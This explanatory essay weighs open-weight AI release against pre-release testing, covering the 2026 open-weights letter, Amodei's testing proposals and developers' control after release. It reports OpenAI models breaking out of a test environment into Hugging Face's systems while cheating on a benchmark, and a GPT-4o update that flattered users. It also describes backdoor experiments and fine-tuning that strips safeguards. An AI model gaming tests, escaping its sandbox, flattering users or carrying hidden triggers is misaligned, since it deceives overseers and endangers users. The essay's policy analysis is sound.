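# Whether humans can determine what AI systems can and cannot do when models and methods are published

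## What it means to determine what an AI system can do

A large AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a short, fairly standard program and a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine how the model behaves. In training, computers adjust the weights over and over until the model does well on its training material. Nobody can simply tell from the weights what the finished model will be able to do, so developers learn that mostly by trying it out.

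Some developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to closed models. The weights stay on the company's servers, which receive customers' questions and send back answers. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The Beijing company Moonshot AI did this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model at the time, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Developers also publish methods, in papers and as code, and other developers build on them. Whether people can still determine what AI systems can and cannot do under these conditions is two questions, because "determine" has two meanings.

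### Finding out and deciding

To determine something can mean to find it out, as a laboratory determines a blood type, or to decide it, as a court determines a sentence. Finding out what an AI model can do means establishing, through tests or study, which tasks people can get it to perform. People decide what it can do by choosing its training data, training it to refuse certain requests, limiting who gets access, or withdrawing it.

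Finding out what an AI system can do and deciding what it can do are separate tasks, and either can succeed when the other fails. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. After the release, outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. These problems should have been found before release, but OpenAI could still restore the previous version, and did, because customers accessed the model through OpenAI.

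People can know what an AI system can do without being able to control its use. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These models' capabilities are known, but the copies are on private machines, and there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing them.

OpenAI has also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If outsiders had found the GPT-4o fault in that model, OpenAI could have done little more than publish a corrected version and ask people to switch.

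The two senses are still connected, because someone who wants to restrict a capability has to know, or at least suspect, that it exists. With an open-weight model, they have to know early. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Their guidelines do not come from opponents of openness. They are the joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own GLM models. If a dangerous capability is discovered late in a closed model, the developer can still restrict it, although harm may have occurred in the meantime, whereas a late discovery about an open model may change very little.

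### Capability, elicitation and safeguards

A model's capability is what people can get it to do with a stated amount of effort, tools and further training. This can be quite different from what it does by default when someone types in a question. According to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*, the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base in November 2026, after the stage of training where a model takes in knowledge but before it had learned to hold a conversation. Judged by its default behaviour, it would seem a poor assistant. But Baidu meant it for developers who would train it further, and what it can do after that training is what matters to them and to anyone worried about misuse.

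Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through better instructions, tools, repeated attempts or more training. Test results depend on how much of this the tester did. When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo, it scored the model on several tests by single attempts. A tester who let the model try each problem fifty times and counted any success would probably get a higher score from the same weights. A claim that a model "cannot" do something therefore assumes some amount of elicitation, whether or not the person making it says how much.

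Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. It changes the weights, so it can change what the model can do as well as how it responds. Extra training by the original developer can do the same. The French company Mistral opened its Large 4 model to users as a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training in between had raised its results in coding and cyber defence. An evaluator who had tested the preview would have had to repeat the tests on the published model.

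A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. (Casper and colleagues use the narrower term "technical safeguard" for risk management techniques based on machine learning methods, which excludes measures such as usage policies.) Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers, which anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave out. Others are built into the weights, and two releases from late 2026 took different approaches to this, by their developers' accounts. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses nearly all malicious requests about cyberattacks but concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Moonshot instead removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos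 de Kimi K3.1 Pro* relays the company's claim that the model is weaker in that field than an unrestricted version, though Moonshot's own figures show that it still has considerable ability there. Training a model to refuse discourages the use of a capability it still has, while removing training data is meant to keep the capability from arising at all.

The frontier means the most capable models that exist at a given time, so a model that has not changed can drop off it when more capable ones appear.

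### Degrees of openness

People often say "open source" when they mean "open-weight". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* separates the two, defines open source as public source code, and adds that some models, such as Kimi, can be both. That definition works for ordinary software, because a programmer with the source code can rebuild the program, but not for an AI model, because most of its behaviour comes from the training data and how the developer used it. Tse and colleagues therefore classify most supposedly open-source frontier models as open-weight only. Like the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation, which both publish definitions of openness, they treat it as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer releases and under which licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable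 open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

An open-weight release lets anyone with the right equipment run the model in private, examine its internal workings, fine-tune it and share the result. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, and running it takes a server with roughly eight specialised Nvidia graphics cards, as CafeF notes. That rules out most homes but very few companies. Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of the very largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This seems reasonable for now, but *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points out that published weights also allow other organisations to host a model. Someone who rents access from such a host does not need a server.

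A fully open-source release includes the training data and training code as well as the weights. An outsider can then look up what the model learned from and, with enough computing power, train it again with something changed. An outsider who has only the weights can do neither. They can test whether the model is weak in some field, but have to take the developer's word for what it left out of the training data. Mozilla describes one complete release, by a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. Kimi K3 falls between a weights-only release and a complete one. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) lists the weights, a technical report and key training infrastructure as what Moonshot published, but not the training data.

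A technique can be published without a model, for example as a paper on a new design or as a piece of code. DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese developer, released a technical report together with V4.1 Flash, the first and smallest model in a new family of designs. The company later published the code it uses to serve that model to customers on Huawei's chips, but udn's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* notes that anyone who wants to run a complete online service must still supply several other components. Outsiders can typically use a published technique to build or run something only if they also have the computing power, data and skilled staff.

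Techniques are in one respect harder to control than weights. A technique can be applied to models that nobody has built yet, so no test of an existing model can cover all its uses. Even if a government managed to recall every copy of a dangerous model, people who had read about the technique would still know how to make another.

### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models as of 3 December 2026, at a level a publicly available closed model had reached about three months earlier. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reports the release on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The leading American open-weight model is Ergo,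 whose weights Amazon published on 1 December.

Amazon's own comparison included, among other rivals, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. DeepSeek's current entry is V4.1 Flash, from September, which succeeds the smaller of its V4 models. The list will soon change. Tencent announced a model called Hy4 on 4 November and promised to release the weights, but gave no date.

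Their licences differ, mostly about money:

- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes under the MIT licence, a standard permissive licence that allows commercial use, as Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports.
- Under the licence for Mistral Large 4, anyone may train the model further and use it commercially, but a company that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral.
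- Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and take in more than 20 million dollars a year, and it obliges very large products to display the model's name.
- Ergo is free to use and modify, subject to Amazon's acceptable use policy, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026).

Only Amazon's condition is mainly about conduct, and to enforce it Amazon would first have to learn that someone had broken it.

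### What a developer can do after release

Casper and colleagues and Tse and colleagues describe much the same change in a developer's position once the weights are out.

| After release | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The developer can go on testing the version that its customers use. | The developer can go on testing the version it published, but many modified versions are unknown to it. |
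| Watch its use | The developer can monitor requests, check who its customers are and close accounts. | The developer sees what happens on its own service, if it runs one, and nothing of copies elsewhere. |
| Repair | The developer can roll out one fix to all users. | The developer can publish a corrected version, which helps only where users adopt it. |
| Withdraw | The developer can switch the model off or restore an earlier version. | The developer can stop offering the model, but existing copies go on working. |

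With closed models, monitoring and repair support each other. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered some people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Every step depended on the requests passing through Anthropic's own system. But Tse and colleagues note that even closed providers have a limited view of what their customers do with a model.

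The open-weight column also has an entry, because a developer can stop serving a model itself. After releasing V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek announced that from 14 September it would use that model to answer all requests for the older V4-Pro, until V4.1-Pro was ready. Its reasons were performance and cost, but a developer worried about safety could do the same. Everyone who relies on the developer's service then loses the older model, which Casper and colleagues acknowledge is a real reduction in access. The change does not affect people who have downloaded the weights.

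### Who needs to know, and who needs to restrict

Developers have the most power to decide what an AI system can do, but with an open-weight model they lose nearly all of that power once they release it. So before release they need to know what other people could modify the model to do, as well as what it does unmodified. Outside evaluators, such as academics and testing institutes, need enough access to check the developer's claims, and public weights give them much of that access without requiring anyone's permission. These evaluators cannot restrict a model themselves, and in the GPT-4o case their findings had an effect because OpenAI acted on them.

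Governments need to know about foreign models as well as domestic ones, and some public bodies test models themselves. Governments often try to restrict how a model is used rather than what it can do. In November 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended restricting new deployments of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security systems and other sensitive applications unless independently evaluated safeguards are in place, according to Anews. Such a rule could keep a model out of a power station's control room, but it would not change what the model can do for someone who runs it at home.

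Downstream users are everyone who uses or modifies a published model, from hospitals to criminals. The well-meaning ones need to know how the model behaves in their own setting. They also need to check again after any fine-tuning, because Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless, commonly used training data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Customers have told Amazon that open weights put them in control of their AI. They are right in the sense that matters most, because open release moves the ability to oversee and repair a model from the developer to the people who hold copies. A hospital can add restrictions that suit its patients, and someone else can remove restrictions, without the developer learning of either change.

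## The view that open models are easier to examine

Researchers, security firms and journalists are among those who have copies of open-weight models. Supporters of open release think this makes AI systems easier to understand, and eventually safer, because so many people can look for problems. The best-known statement of this view is Nvidia's open letter to American policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

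### The July 2026 letter

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the letter on 24 July 2026. They included the chip designer Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, the defence contractor Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Model developers that already published weights, such as Meta and Mistral, also signed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. By 3 August, the copy that Microsoft hosts, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

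The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. A White House adviser had just accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an Anthropic model. The signatories do not mention China, but Tom's Hardware points out that the letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

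Most of the letter is about economics. Its two-paragraph safety argument has four premises: outsiders can inspect and test models they can download, closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, many testers find more problems than a few testers do, and rules should follow demonstrated harm.

Academic researchers had already made a more careful version of the case. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) is a Stanford brief for policymakers, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops the case at greater length. The researchers expect many of the same benefits as the signatories, but they say much more about what weights do not reveal.

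### What a download allows

People can still learn a good deal about a closed model by using it through the developer's service, as the outside evaluators of GPT-4o did. But the developer chooses which version they see and which filters are applied to it, and can close their accounts.

Kapoor and colleagues describe researchers who used models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, because most closed models would have suppressed that speech. Closed developers also regularly retire models, which prevents anyone from repeating earlier experiments on them. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as someone keeps the file. Researchers can also fine-tune it to see what it could do after more training, usually with more freedom than a closed developer allows.

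Outsiders who have a model's weights but not its training data may not notice if the model saw the test questions during training, which would make its score too high. Kapoor and colleagues therefore say that even the basic validity of an evaluation depends on some openness about data. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) names a few groups that publish data and code along with the weights, such as EleutherAI and Ai2, but these groups do not make the leading open-weight models. Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

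Legal risk may be part of the reason. Bommasani and colleagues observed that a developer that discloses its training data runs a greater risk of copyright lawsuits than one that uses the same data without disclosing it.

An incident in the same month seemed to illustrate the premise about undetected failures in closed models. Axios reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The public could not examine those models' weights beforehand, but it is unclear whether doing so would have helped, since the test environment also failed and Hugging Face could study the attack from its own logs.

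What happened next is better evidence for openness. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the logs on security grounds, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines. That shows that open models can be useful to people investigating an incident, which is a different claim from saying that outsiders would have seen it coming. (Whether attackers gain even more from open models is a separate dispute.)

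### Many testers and few

A developer has a limited number of testers, and they tend to share assumptions. Outsiders speak other languages, work in other professions and try things nobody at the company thought of. Kapoor and colleagues argue from the history of digital technology that wider scrutiny, including by people from the groups most exposed to harm, reveals problems developers missed.

One study cited in support of this view is Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 test of commercial software that classifies people's gender from photographs. The study shows what outsiders can find, but they tested the software without access to its inner workings. So part of the benefit comes from having many testers, and a closed developer could provide some of that too by giving more people access and permission to probe.

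The argument also assumes that people will do the testing. Kapoor and colleagues are clear that publishing weights makes outside evaluation possible but does not guarantee that it happens. Millions of people can download a model, but far fewer have the skill to evaluate it, and the largest models need expensive servers. (How much outsiders have found in practice is a question for evidence, not for the argument itself.)

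Some faults would escape even a very large number of testers. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The backdoor stayed dormant until a particular trigger appeared, and then the model handed over a software project's login credentials. Testers who never use the trigger will see a normal model, and the researchers thought that almost nothing companies run today would detect the backdoor. However, ProjectDiscovery is itself an outside tester, and it could run this experiment because Alibaba had published the weights.

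Many testers therefore seem more likely to find the problems that come up in varied use than the ones that someone has deliberately hidden.

### Rules that follow demonstrated harm

The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and object to the assumption that closed systems are safer by default. Bommasani and colleagues give the best reason for tying protections to demonstrated harms. When they reviewed the main kinds of misuse in 2023, the best-documented harms from open models were sexual images of people made without their consent and child sexual abuse material. Some policymakers were proposing to license models trained with a great deal of computing power. Such a rule would have missed the image models people were using to cause these harms, because those models took far less computing power to train.

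In other fields they thought it was often better to intervene outside the model, for example by screening customers who order biological sequences. They also worried about rules that look neutral but are much harder for open developers to follow. A developer that is liable for everything people do with modified copies may stop publishing weights, and then outsiders can no longer examine its models.

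In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. By late 2026, OpenAI's closed models had broken into a real company, and Mistral had conceded that its open-weight Large 4 could make real attacks easier. These facts don't show how much risk open release adds to what people could already do, but they make it harder to treat AI-assisted attacks as speculation.

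Even with more evidence, this premise would have another problem, because waiting for harm to appear is riskier when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method for assessing known risks does not cover risks nobody has thought of yet, and a developer can hardly test for those before release.

### The comparison with open-source software

The signatories rely heavily on the history of open-source software, which they take as proof that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. In the 1980s, they write, open-source programmers challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code, and open-source software now supports most of the internet.

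Open-source software has a good record. Bommasani and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that about €1 billion of investment in it added between €65 billion and €95 billion to the European economy. They also quote the US Department of Defense, which holds that continuous review by many people removes defects the core developers might have missed. They themselves claim only that there is no empirical evidence that open-source software is less secure than closed software. They describe open models as "reminiscent of, but not the same as" open-source software, because developers build models from data as well as code.

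The first big difference is in how well people can read what is published. Kapoor and colleagues reproduce a short piece of real code that has a security flaw because it copies a message into another part of the computer's memory without checking that there is enough room. A competent programmer can find the faulty line, add the missing check and understand why that fixes the flaw.

Nobody can read a model's weights directly, because none of the numbers is labelled. Researchers can sometimes work out how a model does something. In 2022, Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object of a sentence. But that is one narrow skill in a model with 124 million weights, and Kimi K3 has more than twenty thousand times as many. An inspector might also have to find a very small change. In a more recent experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a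 lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights, according to Help Net Security.

Someone who downloads a model mostly learns about it by running it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, sums up the letter's security argument as letting more researchers "audit code and patch vulnerabilities", a description that fits open-source software better than it fits open models.

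Open models also differ from software in how faults are repaired, because the people running a model may not want the repair. Critics say that a corrected model does not reach existing copies, but a security update also does nothing for a computer whose owner never installs it. A software flaw usually puts the person running the software at risk, so they have a reason to update. A hospital has the same reason to replace a model that gives bad medical advice. But if a model helps people plan attacks, the people misusing it would like to keep the faulty version.

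The comparison works fairly well for faults that hurt the user and badly for capabilities that hurt other people. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, says that everyone can see the vulnerabilities of open models but that this also allows people to fix them, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* This is reasonable for faults that hurt the user, but having a fix available is not enough when a capability hurts other people.

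### What the signatories concede

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that the original developer cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that prohibition would be the wrong response.

This concession affects their claim about knowledge as well as control. Outside testers usually examine the version the developer published, and their findings may not apply to a modified copy that someone else is running. In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia, two of the letter's most prominent signatories, warned in joint guidance that a company may download a copy that somebody has already altered, and that the change may have weakened its safeguards without reducing its performance.

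They advise companies to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file is the one the developer released. Their reason, as quoted by Help Net Security, is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". However, a signature does not show what the developer trained into the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights. Even so, Anthropic wrote three days after the letter that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

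### Who gains from openness

Many of the signatories make money when open models spread. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Tom's Hardware explains that companies often run open models on their own servers or with regional providers, and that these buyers, unlike Google and Amazon, have no in-house chips to use instead of Nvidia's. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir have argued that open models will help their customers control costs, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. Mistral and Meta publish models, and Hugging Face distributes them.

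These interests are a good reason to check the signatories' claims, but they do not make the claims false. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that the leading closed developers would gain if Washington blocked their Chinese competitors, so anyone who dismisses the letter because of the signatories' motives would have to dismiss much of the opposition too. OpenAI and Google signed despite selling closed models, which makes the letter somewhat more credible, although signing did not commit them to publishing anything.

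People with less at stake make similar arguments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that sells no models, defends open models in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, mainly out of concern for innovation and liberty. Most of the academic authors work at universities, but Kapoor and colleagues include people from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and EleutherAI, all of which later signed the letter.

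Anyone can test the main premises without trusting the signatories, by checking whether outsiders learn more from weights than from a developer's service and whether they find faults that the developer missed. The signatories' interests may show more clearly in what they left out. They ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets, which would help outsiders study AI, but they do not offer to publish the training data behind their own models.

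## The view that testing must come before release

People who want testing before release agree with the July letter about many of the benefits of open models. But they think someone needs to find any dangerous capabilities before release, because that is the last time a developer or a government can decide what a model will be used for.

Dario Amodei made this case in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues had already set out the argument at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought open release had so far done more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some later models to be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially". Those models might become safe to publish once safeguards improved or society was better prepared.

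### Release cannot be undone

A published model has no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues put it, and a corrected version helps only where people adopt it. Even users who mean no harm may not want it, because a safety update often removes something the model could do. In Seger and colleagues' example, people who make nude art with an image generator have a good reason to keep the old version if the new one refuses to draw nudity.

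Waiting to release a model is more valuable because release is irreversible, and a developer that waits can still publish later. Irreversibility alone is not a reason to keep a model closed, since nobody can recall a published book either. Waiting also deprives people of a model they would have used, and it achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already public.

### What else a developer loses

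Besides irreversible spread, Casper and colleagues cite the lack of central monitoring and how easily users can remove safeguards or add harmful capabilities.

Their list also includes two less obvious difficulties. Open models often pass through many developers in several countries, any of whom can introduce a harmful behaviour, so it is harder to establish who is responsible. Researchers also struggle to track where the models go and what people do with them. This is a problem for the letter's proposal that rules should follow demonstrated harms, because harm that nobody can trace to a model is hard to demonstrate.

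Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious. Seger and colleagues say that adding a dangerous capability is usually harder than removing a filter, because it takes suitable data, computing power and skill. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can at least inspect the data its customers submit, but Casper and colleagues note that researchers have undone safeguards through such services too.

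Casper and colleagues present this list as a research agenda, and they say the same features of open models also spread research and decentralise power. Their co-authors include both Elizabeth Seger and Rishi Bommasani, whose Stanford brief was much more favourable to openness. The two sides seem to agree on most of these facts but to disagree about how much danger follows from them.

### When one misuse is enough

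Companies and governments tolerate some misuse of most technologies. If people use a model to write spam, the damage grows with the number of spammers, and there is time to respond. But a single successful attempt to engineer a pandemic could be a catastrophe.

Running a model is also much cheaper than training one. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023, cost at least $1.7 million to train and about $4 an hour to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a far more expensive server, but running it still costs far less than training it. An attacker may not need to run it for long, since finding a single serious flaw in a power grid's software could be enough.

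The signatories of the July letter reply that defenders can use the same models. Whether that is enough depends on what researchers call the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with defending against it. Seger and colleagues take their analysis of it from Shevlane and Dafoe, who ask:

- whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway
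- how well each side can use it
- how many people will help to find defences
- whether good fixes exist
- how easily those fixes spread

Ordinary software does well by these standards, but AI models do worse, partly because developers' fixes for them tend to be incomplete. Seger and colleagues conclude that open release favours attackers more for AI than for software, but they call this conclusion tentative and expect the balance to vary from model to model.

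Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. He claims only that openness is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, treated Anthropic's own closed model Claude Mythos Preview as proof of the cyber risks, but wrote that biological risks "may soon follow", so the example that best supports his argument was still a forecast. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake. They are right that the record proves little about more capable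 models, but it also doesn't show that those models are dangerous, and this uncertainty is a good reason to test them.

### What Amodei asks for

Amodei wants mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, here meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

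He does not ask for a ban on open models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks testing is the way to learn whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules as one possible way to make open models safer.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) had already suggested applying such rules to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then examine the models and publish a review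 of each developer's risk report.

The financial thresholds exempt small companies, but they could also exempt a developer that gives away a very capable model and earns little from it. Anthropic suggests that governments may later need a threshold based on capability.

Amodei writes in the June essay that a frontier model, like an aircraft, should have to pass technical tests, and that its release should be "blocked or reversed" if it is not safe enough. Regulators can ground an aircraft that is already flying, but they can only block the release of an open-weight model, not reverse it. The framework's most drastic remedy, restricting access to models already in use, would also not reach downloaded copies.

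The framework's timetable also suits closed models better. It ties the outside review to risk reports that developers publish every six months, so a developer could apparently release a model between reviews. That gap is tolerable only if the developer can still withdraw the model, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

Amodei has since proposed checks that begin earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes risk assessment and testing among its five principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release. The authorities could stop training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

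Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, go further by putting the burden of proof on the developer. They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They also explain that voluntary caution is not enough, because one company may decide that a model is too dangerous to publish and another can still publish a similar one after hardly any evaluation.

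A model that fails testing can still be partly opened. Seger and colleagues suggest giving selected auditors privileged access, or widening access in stages. Either would preserve some of the outside scrutiny that supporters of openness want, though the developer would still control who takes part.

### Why he opposes a ban on use

Officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei thinks such a ban would address neither of his two main fears.

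His greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. It makes no difference to this whether American companies use Chinese models, or even whether the weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. (Against this threat he favours limits on chip sales and on industrial-scale distillation.)

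He also fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models. A ban on business use would not stop them, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" and anyone planning an attack could download the weights anyway. He concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal.

An American testing law could stop Amazon from publishing a dangerous model, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing one in Beijing, and the weights would be available in America within hours. Amodei accepts this and says that effective testing would have to be global, with the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, since China also has an interest in preventing them.

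That hope is reasonable for one of the three risks Amodei wants to test for. It is less clear that governments would cooperate on cyber capabilities, which their own militaries and intelligence services may want. He is also asking for help from a government that he wants to deprive of chips.

### The interests of closed developers

Cheap open models threaten Anthropic's business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* describes Sacks as a former White House AI czar.

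Some independent experts are suspicious too. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke of King's College London calls it "very suspicious timing" that American companies called for slower AI development just as Chinese open models were undercutting their prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both also believe the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

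Amodei can point out that he opposed the ban on Chinese models, though it would have helped Anthropic directly, and that his tests would apply to Anthropic's own products. People who sell no models also want testing, including Özcan and colleagues and Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Shepard and Eastland report that Warner called for mandatory tests the week before Amodei's statement.

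Even so, identical tests would not affect all developers equally. A closed developer whose model shows a dangerous capability can add filters, monitor its customers and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but an open developer cannot rely on those measures. The difference in risk may justify this unequal effect, but it would still give closed developers an advantage, so it matters a great deal who designs the tests. Anthropic's framework proposes evaluators with no financial interest in the developer and suggests that an agency could assign them at random in high-stakes cases.

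### Theft and misuse of closed models

A developer can lose control of a model without deciding to publish it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week they had leaked online. Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to be frequent. People also misuse closed models through the developer's service. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that AI companies already see attempts at cyber and biological misuse in their usage data.

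These facts weaken any claim that closed models are safe, but they are consistent with testing both open and closed models. Anthropic's framework says that a model which is safe to deploy "is not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied", and would require developers to protect their weights from outsiders and from their own staff. InfoCom reports that the company has also postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Evaluators should arguably also test closed models without their outer filters, since a thief could run the models without those filters.

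### Whether tests can answer the question

A test before release has to establish what people could do with a model after modifying it and combining it with tools that may not exist yet. Seger and colleagues themselves say that such changes can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are "untestable at the pre-release stage". If that is right, people's ability to modify open models makes testing both more important and less reliable. Seger and colleagues reply that evaluators should at least consider how others might fine-tune the model.

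Tests can still be useful if they miss some dangers. When evaluators find that a model gives substantial help with biological weapons, the developer has a strong reason not to publish it, whereas a good result is weaker evidence that publication is safe. (How far tests can ever rule a capability out is a separate question.)

Testing before release also needs evaluators, and Anthropic admits that the discipline is young and that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines another proposal, under which CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. A late result would change very little for an open-weight model. The institute concludes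 that the requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's staff and tools.

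## The view that control must rest on something other than the model

Mandatory testing helps only while governments can stop developers from publishing models that fail. Some researchers doubt that governments will be able to do this for long, because the methods are public, training keeps getting cheaper and developers work under many governments. Some of these researchers want to prepare society for capabilities that will spread anyway. Others want to limit the chips that training requires, or to stop the most advanced development.

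Few people rely on only one of these measures. Amodei, for instance, wants chip limits as well as tests.

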